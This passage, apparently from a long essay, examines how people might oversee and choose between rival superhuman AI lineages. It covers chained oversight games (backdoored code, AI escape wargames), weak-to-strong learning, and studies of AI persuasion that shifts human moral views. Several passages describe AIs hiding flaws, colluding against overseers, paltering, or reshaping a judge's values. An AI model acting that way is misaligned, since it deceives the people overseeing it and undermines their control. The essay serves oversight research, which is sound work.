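These scores measure skill at a particular game, and each model has one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. To see how skill depends on general capability, the researchers compared the scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill to rise steadily with capability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, getting a little smarter makes no difference, just as a slightly smarter toddler still loses every game of chess. On the upper plateau, a player has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. When models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, their results roughly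 followed this pattern.

People who cannot follow a lineage's moral arguments at all are on the lower plateau, like the toddler, and being slightly better informed would not help them judge its values. A chain of assistants therefore has to start with moral questions on which people are already competent.

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games that resemble real oversight problems. They used the results to estimate how often a whole chain of Guards would succeed if the final Houdini were 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

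| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find, with other villagers, the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI at a fictional company from escaping during five simulated months | 9.4% |

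At a gap of 400 points, people voting in Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. That gap is large but hardly superhuman, and the estimates generally fall as the Houdini gets stronger. The estimates are also the best the Guards could do, since the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the highest success rate. Debate looks much safer than the other games only because it has two possible answers. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than no oversight.

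The separate games gave more encouraging results. In Mafia, models got better at both roles as their general capability rose, but they improved faster as villagers. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did, because stronger models were better at writing flawed programs that still passed the ordinary tests. They were no better at hiding the flaws, since Guards caught about the same share of those programs.

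Nobody ran a chain from end to end. The researchers fitted lines to the results of single games and calculated the rest, assuming that neither side ever reached a plateau. They also told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a system with its own reasons to misbehave may act differently. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind current ones. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how a chain would do today. The method of calculation is more useful, because it shows what a chain needs to succeed.

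### Five links

The chain works only if every link does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the links' chances of success. If five links are each 90 per cent reliable and fail independently, the whole chain works with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. For the chain to be 90 per cent reliable, each link would have to be about 98 per cent reliable.

Each added link shortens the steps but adds another chance of failure. Suppose the lineages are 1,200 points above the first human judge, and skill at the game rises point for point with general capability. In an easy game, checking is easier than cheating, so a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general capability, while in an even game it has no advantage.

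| Links | Capability gap at each link | Easy game, each link holds | Easy game, whole chain holds | Even game, whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 3% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 600 | 50% | 25% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 400 | 76% | 44% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 200 | 91% | 56% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 100 | 95% | 52% | less than 0.001% |

In the easy game, six links raise the chance of success from very low to more than half. In the even game, extra links make success less likely, and Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is then best. So a chain can only extend an advantage that the judge already has. Some moral checks, such as looking for contradictions in what a lineage has said, probably favour the judge. It is much less clear that a wrong answer about the value of future people is easier to expose than to defend.

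The figure of 59 per cent is correct only if the five assistants fail independently. If they always fail together, perhaps because they learnt the same mistake from human texts, the chain holds 90 per cent of the time. If no two ever fail together, it holds only 50 per cent of the time. Reliability may also fall towards the top of the chain, where people can examine less for themselves. If it drops in equal steps from 90 per cent for the first assistant to 70 per cent for the fifth, and failures are independent, the chain holds about 32 per cent of the time.

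A broken chain might still lead to the better lineage by luck. With two lineages and purely random errors, a chain that holds 59 per cent of the time would lead to the right choice about 80 per cent of the time. But a dishonest assistant's errors would not be random, and it could deliberately cause the wrong verdict.

People would also have to repeat the exercise, because each lineage keeps producing new generations. Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life for control, assuming that one failure is permanent. If each year's check fails with probability *p*, control has an even chance of lasting ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) years. That is 6.6 years when *p* is 0.1, and 1.3 years when people rely on the five-link chain and *p* is 0.41. The assumption is pessimistic, because people might discover a bad choice and reverse it, but they could do so only if the chosen lineage had not yet become too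 powerful to demote.

Values can also drift when every assistant in the chain applies its standard correctly. Suppose people begin with a critical-level view that sets the level at 10, and each assistant approves any successor whose level is within 2 points of its own. The level could then move from 10 to 8, then 6, then 4. Below about 4.1, the critical-level view ranks world B, with its 100 million people at a welfare of 5, above world A. After three approvals, the latest assistant would favour the world that the people who started the chain considered a disaster. The change might be progress if each assistant had thought harder than the one before, but people could not tell by checking each successor only against its predecessor. They would also need to compare the latest assistant with their own starting point.

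### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI explored a way to rely less on checking. They studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weak model's answers, including its mistakes. The weak model stood in for people, and the strong model for a superhuman system. If the strong model already knows more than the weak one, the weak model's answers might be enough to show it which task to do, and it could then do the task better than the weak model can.

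The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the student closed. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 90 per cent right if it learnt from correct answers. A student that learns from the weak teacher and gets 75 per cent right has closed half the gap. GPT-4 closed roughly half the gap on language tasks when it learnt from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The share rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's.

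Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where the student usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Of the tasks tested, this one is the closest to judging between value systems, although predicting what people like is still very different from knowing what is good.

Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan proposed in 2024 that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making other errors. Careless mistakes are hard to copy because they follow no pattern, but a prejudice does follow one, so a superhuman student could learn it easily. If people consistently undervalued some kind of being, a lineage trained on their judgments might learn that prejudice more accurately than a weaker model would.

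By 2026, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had set up an automated AI researcher to look for better weak-to-strong methods. The work suits an AI because the score is easy to compute, but computing it requires the right answers. Without them, nobody can tell how well the strong model could have done, or how much of the gap between its weak teacher and that level it has closed. A developer who tried the method on population ethics, which has no agreed answers, would be unable to tell whether the model had improved on its human teachers or merely moved away from their views.

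### Judgment without an answer key

The arithmetic of the chain takes each link's reliability as given, but people would have to measure it. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so this judge would be right equally often. But the judge would provide no oversight, and would be wrong whenever the AI lied.

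Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the AI argues for that instead. The advantage of honesty is then log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. It is zero with the judge who believes everything. In a small experiment with 100 mathematics problems, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. A judge who could question a single adviser did worse by this measure than one who heard no advice, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead. The researchers caution that methods which do well on such tests may work only where correct answers are available.

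AI assistants have made quick progress where results can be measured. In 2026, Anthropic built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, each of which tries to correct one fault in another model. Each researcher reads the literature, proposes a training method, tries it for about half an hour on a single chip, and uses the benchmark scores to improve its next attempt. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because it can use a benchmark, rather than fallible people, to check whether a fix works. It cites Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research is more dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment can let errors through.

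Choosing what research to do is one of those tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four people assessing each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of others 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. After the discussions, preferences that someone held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the discussion 68 per cent of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton kept only these confident preferences, and only where the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label 77 per cent of the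 time.

The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the labels. The others scored as low as 41 per cent, and none did clearly better than guessing. Even the 60 per cent could be luck, because if 19 people tossed coins for 92 independent pairs, the best would do that well about half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score each proposal separately, which suggests some real ability.

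Part of its trouble came from a bias towards judging proposals by how well they answered a question. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each group of proposals in response to a question, and the models focused on it even though they saw the same scoring instructions as the researchers, which said not to. Fable 5 correctly judged 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it correctly judged only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

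Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance on *TASTE*, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues warn that so few pairs make it hard to compare the models with one another. In the model of Engels and colleagues, skill rises with general capability once a player is past the lower plateau. If AI systems are still on that plateau when they judge research, assistants could become much more capable along a chain without getting any better at judging it.

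The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar contrast in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), crediting OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He adds that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, but it points to a weakness of any chain of AI assistants. If the assistants grade a stronger system, that system has an incentive to learn what they rate highly, and people may not notice that this differs from what they wanted.

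The gap between people and models in *TASTE* may be narrower than it looks. The human labels came from people who had discussed the proposals, while each model worked alone. The ten researchers came from just two organisations, so they may share opinions that other experts would reject. Most importantly, *TASTE* measures agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks when it disagreed with them for good reasons.

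Filtering for agreement also removes the kind of question on which lineages would differ. If people split evenly between the totalist lineage and its critical-level rival, the comparison would never enter a test like *TASTE*. Baig and colleagues analysed why the researchers disagreed. In 21 per cent of cases, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 23 per cent they expected different things to work. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. An assistant with poor judgment could still fix the last two problems by pointing to the passage or the paper.

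Assistants may also be better at finding faults than at deciding what to do about them. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had used AI tools to review their own work, and these reviews raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. Two cases are not much evidence, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Still, a person given the same list of faults might have changed direction.

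### Assistants that take a side

The assistants discussed so far have been outsiders, but perhaps only members of superhuman lineages can judge those lineages. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. *TASTE* could not have shown such a preference between lineages, because one model wrote all the proposals.

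A model can prefer its own work without being loyal to itself, because the same training shapes both its answers and its standards, so the answers tend to meet the standards. The size of this bias matters more to a judge than its cause. If an assistant prefers its own lineage's work 95 per cent of the time when that work is better, and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse, a judge who starts with even odds should be only about 70 per cent confident in that lineage's work after a verdict in its favour. A verdict for the rival should make the judge about 92 per cent confident in the rival's work, because the assistant would rarely give that verdict if its own lineage's work were better. The judge can use a biased assistant this way only after measuring the bias, which takes cases where people already know whose work is better. An assistant that knew about the calculation could also exploit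 it by praising a rival that it secretly favoured.

Hiding who wrote what may help when assistants judge essays or programs, especially if a third system first rewrites them all in one style. It cannot do much when they judge values, because an assistant can tell where an argument that world B is better than world A came from, however it is reworded. A totalist assistant that prefers this argument to its rival's may not be making a correctable mistake, since it can only compare the two value systems by its own values. Any assistant that can rank value systems must weigh some things above others, so there may be no neutral assistant to use as a judge.

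Consulting one assistant from each lineage would at least make their partiality visible. If the totalist and critical-level assistants each recommend their own lineage, the judge learns almost nothing about which lineage is better. But each assistant has a motive to look for faults in the other lineage, and will probably find some that a person would miss. Each also has a motive to invent faults, so the judge should give weight to accusations that come with something a person can check, such as two contradictory statements or a record of what the lineage did.

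Rival assistants may sometimes cooperate. If two assistants each miss a serious fault one time in ten, independently, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if they agree to keep quiet about it, the second assistant adds no protection. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but they leave this possibility out of their study. Lineages that compete for first place could still share an interest in weakening human control, because the winner would then be free to do as it liked. Copies of one model might be able to cooperate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would hide.

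In a chain built within a single lineage, each generation helps people examine the next. This helps because an older model may understand its successor's workings better than an outsider would. But if the older model has a slightly distorted view of what matters, it will tend to mistake the same distortion in its successor for good sense. The chain could then become one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers. Using an assistant from another lineage every few links would expose some of these errors, but not those that all the lineages share.

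A biased assistant is safest to use for work that does not depend on its values. It could search for cases in which two lineages would act differently, so that people need not read millions of decisions on which the lineages agree. It could also calculate the critical level that decides the dispute over A and B, and anyone could check the figure with a calculator. But if the judge asked the assistant what the level ought to be, the answer would reflect the values of the assistant's own lineage.

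## Can rival AI systems change the judge's own values?

A judge who spends months talking to the totalist and critical-level lineages may end up with different moral views. A lineage that would lose by the judge's original standards could win by changing those standards, and the judge would sincerely believe that the better lineage had won.

Changing someone's values is sometimes acceptable. People consult moral advisers partly hoping to learn something, and Nguyen trusted Scott because Scott's arguments kept changing his mind. The worry is manipulation, which works whether or not the reasons are good. One test is whether the same method would have worked as well for a false conclusion. Flattery can persuade people of any conclusion, but people who check a proof should not be convinced if it has a false step.

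A judge who cannot check the steps of an argument knows only that they feel convinced, and checking for lies will not show whether the reasons were good. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. It raised people's belief by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. About 6 per cent of its claims were still plainly false, but it persuaded people mostly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. The totalist lineage could palter by describing the happiest days of a few people in world B and presenting world A only as a row of figures. But an honest totalist might write the same thing because it believed the judge had been overlooking what those lives were like.

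### Arguing for right and wrong answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can have the same AI argue for both sides and test whether it is easier to persuade people of the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-option quiz questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person earning a bonus for success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

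| Persuader | Correct when persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

People who worked alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time. Claude improved people's accuracy more than a human persuader did when it argued for the truth, but reduced it more when it argued against the truth, so on balance people who listened to Claude did no better than those who worked alone.

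People did become warier of Claude as the questions went on. At the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. A judge can learn wariness this way only by already knowing some of the answers, so a lineage that was right about everything the judge could check and wrong only about population ethics would lose no trust.

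Costello and colleagues also found that, on average, an AI could persuade people of falsehoods about as well as it could correct them. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People thought the AI made stronger arguments and told them more that was new when it argued for the theory. However, large changes were more common when it argued against the theory, with 16 per cent of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

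### More persuasive than champion debaters

Human advocates also try to influence judges, and institutions have long experience of dealing with them. But AI is now better than human advocates at persuading people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, the participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who chatted about something neutral.

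| Persuader | Extra shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they used more facts, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

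The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

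Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. These are correlations, and the experiment changed speed and length together, so it cannot show whether speed or length mattered more. People were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought their partner had made things up.

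Developers can also make a model more persuasive on purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than one point, according to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI cautions that false claims may not themselves be more persuasive, since a model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones.

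Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. But participants had usually talked to the AI once about each policy, whereas a judge might consult a lineage every day.

### Moral views after two weeks

People can change their opinion about a policy because they learnt a fact, without changing their values. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also change the principles people use to judge right and wrong. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue either as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best result, or as a utilitarian, who wants whatever produces the most welfare overall.

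The researchers measured people's principles with 20 dilemmas about harming someone. In ten of them the harm brings a large benefit, and in the other ten it brings too little to justify it even for a utilitarian. Let *b* be the share of the beneficial harms that a person rejects, and *u* the share of the harms with too little benefit. The utilitarian score is

U = *u* − *b*,

because only someone who cares about the benefit will treat the two kinds differently. The deontological score is

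D = *b* ÷ (1 − U),

which estimates how often the person rejects harm when consequences are not deciding the answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms with little benefit and five of the ten beneficial ones has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of about 0.83. Since the scores are separate, a person can become more utilitarian without becoming less of a deontologist.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, chosen at random, and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Those who had talked with the deontological model had higher deontological scores in this last round, while their utilitarian scores had not clearly changed. The utilitarian model had the reverse effect.

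If the scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who had met the deontological model had about a 74 per cent chance of having the higher deontological score straight after the discussions, and a 65 per cent chance two weeks later. The person who had met the utilitarian model had a 76 per cent chance of having the higher utilitarian score, and later a 70 per cent chance. If the groups did not differ, each chance would be 50 per cent. The gap between the groups' deontological scores, measured in standard deviations, shrank by about 40 per cent in two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

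The researchers conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That may be too strong, because people answered the same 20 dilemmas every time and may have remembered what they had decided with the model's help. The second experiment partly tested whether the effect carried over to new questions, which would be more convincing. 274 Americans answered the dilemmas either alone or with one of the models, then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The deontological model raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. The utilitarian model had no comparable effect on views about policy. These results suggest one way the deontological model could have changed political opinions, but they do not show that the groups differed in their overall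 support for the policies.

People were randomly assigned a model and moved towards its views, which is the finding that matters most for a judge. If the discussions had simply helped people find the right answers, both groups should have moved the same way. This could have happened without manipulation, since each model may have offered good reasons that its listeners had not considered. But someone who felt wiser after talking to the utilitarian model would probably have felt just as wise after talking to the deontological one.

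In a smaller experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as promoting a relative who does poor work, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with one that avoided the moral question. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

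When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Ratings after the neutral chats hardly changed. The abstract reports that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes over that period were not statistically significant. Only 26 people had any ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

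One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Their evidence that people were unaware of the influence is weaker. They infer this from people finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but a person can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the chatbot making it.

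### Do rivals cancel each other out?

No one in these two experiments on moral views heard two chatbots argue for opposite principles. A judge of AI lineages would, and the lineages' influences might cancel out, or competition might even bring out the truth. Economists have studied when this happens.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers people who try to influence a decision by providing information that the decision-maker can verify. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive decision-maker who knows little may do well. Suppose the totalist lineage has a record of breaking promises. It will keep quiet about this, but its rival gains by revealing the record, so the judge finds out. When interests are less opposed, competition is generally not enough for a naive decision-maker to do well. In some settings the decision-maker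 must also be sceptical enough to ask what each side would have shown if it had better evidence.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) showed in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition can reduce what people learn. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of being highly effective. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can either publish a test of its drug or stay silent.

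| What the companies do | First company's share of customers | Second company's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 25% | 25% |
| Only the first publishes | 20% | 40% |
| Both publish | 34% | 34% |

If only one company publishes its test results, it will probably reveal that its drug works poorly and send customers to its rival. So each company does better by not publishing, whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would publish. But if each could also test the other's drug, each would want to expose its rival, and customers could learn everything.

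Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that competition is certain to reveal at least as much as collusion, whatever the competitors want, only if each competitor could alone reveal everything that they could reveal together. The judge can help meet that condition by letting each lineage test its rivals and inspect their records, instead of asking each to report on itself.

The prospects are better when competitors have exactly opposite interests. Ravindran and Cui (2020) found in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that most such contests reveal everything, provided that each side has its own independent source of information. Two lineages competing for one leading position have nearly opposite interests, unless both would gain from weaker human control.

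A more recent result deals with AI directly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that competing AIs can serve a user about as well as an AI that fully shared her values, even if none of them does, provided that their values average out to hers. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each of which cares about patients but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors one, the biases cancel in the average, which then matches the doctor's aims.

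In one version, each AI commits to a way of advising, and the user tests them all and then relies only on the best. Her values are a weighted average of the AIs' values, so if every AI preferred some outcome to serving her perfectly, she would prefer it too. If the winner served her badly, she would not prefer that outcome, so at least one AI would gain by offering to serve her better and taking the winner's place.

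The totalist and critical-level lineages illustrate this. Suppose the judge also holds a critical-level view but sets the level at 5, halfway between the critical-level lineage's 10 and the totalist's effective level of 0. World A is then worth 85 million to the judge, and world B is worth nothing. If the judge were unsure of the facts about the two worlds, competition could push the lineages to supply them, even though neither shares the judge's values.

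However, the proof assumes that the judge's values are fixed. If the totalist lineage first persuades the judge to lower the critical level from 5 to 1, world A becomes worth 89 million and world B 400 million, and competition will then help the judge bring about B. The theorem guarantees that competition will serve the values the judge has at the time well, so it offers no protection against a lineage that changes those values beforehand. Collina and colleagues also assume that the user draws the correct conclusions from everything the AIs tell her, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

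A judge could try to adopt a compromise between the lineages' values, but would need to know how much weight to give each. Collina and colleagues had an AI model score 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 differently worded instructions, and compared the scores with a target set by another instruction. The best weighted combination had about half the error of the best single set of scores, but an unweighted average did poorly. The researchers could find good weights because they already knew the target, whereas a judge who is still unsure what to value has no target to fit the weights to.

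### When competition fails

The conditions for these results are hard to meet in a dispute about values. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires information that the judge can verify, but neither lineage can produce a document showing where the critical level lies. So even if competition reveals every relevant fact, the judge may still choose whichever lineage argues better.

A lineage might also gain by burying its rival's one decisive point under 40 minor ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people shifted their views more when they heard more claims, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. These results suggest that real listeners differ from the listener in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, who can process everything at no cost, so that nobody can drown out a rival's information with useless messages.

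Opposing influences are also unlikely to be equal. Suppose each of two lineages would shift the judge by 10 points if it argued alone, and training for persuasion then makes one of them 50 per cent more effective. If the effects subtract, the judge moves 5 points towards that lineage, though its case is no better. Nobody has established that the effects combine this way, but a lineage whose makers refuse to train it for persuasion will probably be at a disadvantage, just as rhetorical devices gave one side an advantage in the detective-story debates.

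Even if the rival lineages' arguments balanced perfectly, they would not show the judge which lineage was right. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied AI models as legal decision-makers, suggests that if a model can't evaluate arguments, two competing ones will sway it equally and its decision will hardly change. A human judge in that position would be safe from manipulation but would learn nothing from the arguments, and would choose based on the views they began with.

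Finally, one lineage may reach the judge first. The competitors in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model choose what to reveal at the same time. If they take turns, each may withhold information for fear that the other will respond by revealing something worse. A lineage with a head start could also draw the judge into one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers before the judge hears from any rival.

It is unclear whether a rival that came later could undo this. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, from a source that could say which claims were false. A rival that criticised a moral argument weeks later would not have that authority.

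### Protecting the judge

The simplest protection is for the judge to limit each lineage to the same number of words and allow time to check one submission before reading the next. In the experiment with debaters, limits on speed and length removed about 4 points of the AI's effect. The AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so the limits would only reduce the danger. They also have drawbacks, because people felt they had learnt less from the limited AI, and a lineage with a good but complicated argument might need more words.

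Another protection is to require honesty. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, but it argued against them about as well as before. In some conversations it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories even without that instruction, but recent models from Anthropic, Google and xAI usually complied. The protection therefore depends on the developer, which may want its own lineage to win. It is also weaker for moral arguments, which can mislead without making a factual claim that a checker could mark as false.

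Warnings work by making people more suspicious in general. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people each discussed with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. Warning people that the chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive, which here helped them keep a mistaken belief. A judge who distrusted every lineage equally would likewise be harder both to mislead and to teach. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, merely disclosing that a message comes from an AI has not been found to make it less persuasive, and a judge of AI lineages already knows that the messages come from AIs.

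Choosing judges who are hard to sway may help. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference. An institution could prefer experienced users who have no special trust in AI, but resistance to persuasion is not the same as good judgement, since these people also changed their views less when the AI was right.

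Waiting could help more, since most of the shift in opinions about policy disappeared within ten months. An institution could hear the lineages, stop all contact with them for several months and then decide. But Lyu et al. and Teng et al. tracked moral views for only two weeks, so nobody knows how long changes in those views last. Avoiding the lineages for months may also be impossible if they already help run the institution.

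Judges can write down their moral views before they hear from any lineage, along with the kinds of argument they think should change those views. This would make any later change visible, though it would not prevent one. A judge who had set the critical level at 5 and now favours 1 could go back over the conversations and look for the reason. If the reason is a new argument that still seems good after a break, the change may be an improvement. If the judge cannot find such an argument, they have good reason to reconsider the old view.

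An institution can go further by using the design of Lyu and colleagues. It would recruit people who have not used any of the lineages and randomly assign them to groups, each of which talks to only one lineage. Suppose half the people in each group initially prefer world A to world B. If 80 per cent of the totalist lineage's group end up preferring B, and 80 per cent of its rival's group end up preferring A, the result mainly shows that both lineages are persuasive. If instead 70 per cent of both groups end up preferring A, even though the totalist lineage argued for B, the result is some evidence of what people would endorse on reflection.

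The test could still mislead if the lineages shared a mistake. Suitable people may also be hard to find, because hundreds of millions already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. An institution that wants to measure how far the lineages change people's values would do best to record those values before the lineages are widely used.

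## Can people find out which values an AI system has?

A judge could settle on the right value system, resist every attempt at persuasion and still promote the wrong lineage. This would happen if the values that the lineage or its developer describes (its stated values) were not the values that guide what it does (its actual values).

A lineage's choices can show that its values differ from the ones it claims. Suppose a lineage says that it holds a critical-level view with the level at 10. It prefers world A to world B, but switches to B when the judge raises everyone's welfare in B from 5 to 8. Nobody who set the level at 10 would switch, because 8 is still below 10 and they would count every life in B as a loss. The first choice fits any level above about 4.1, and the second fits only levels below about 7.2, so the lineage acts as if its level were between the two. It may be lying, it may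 not know its own level, or it may have no stable level.

These choices are hypothetical, and the lineage might choose differently if the people were real. A judge would want to compare several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What a judge can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
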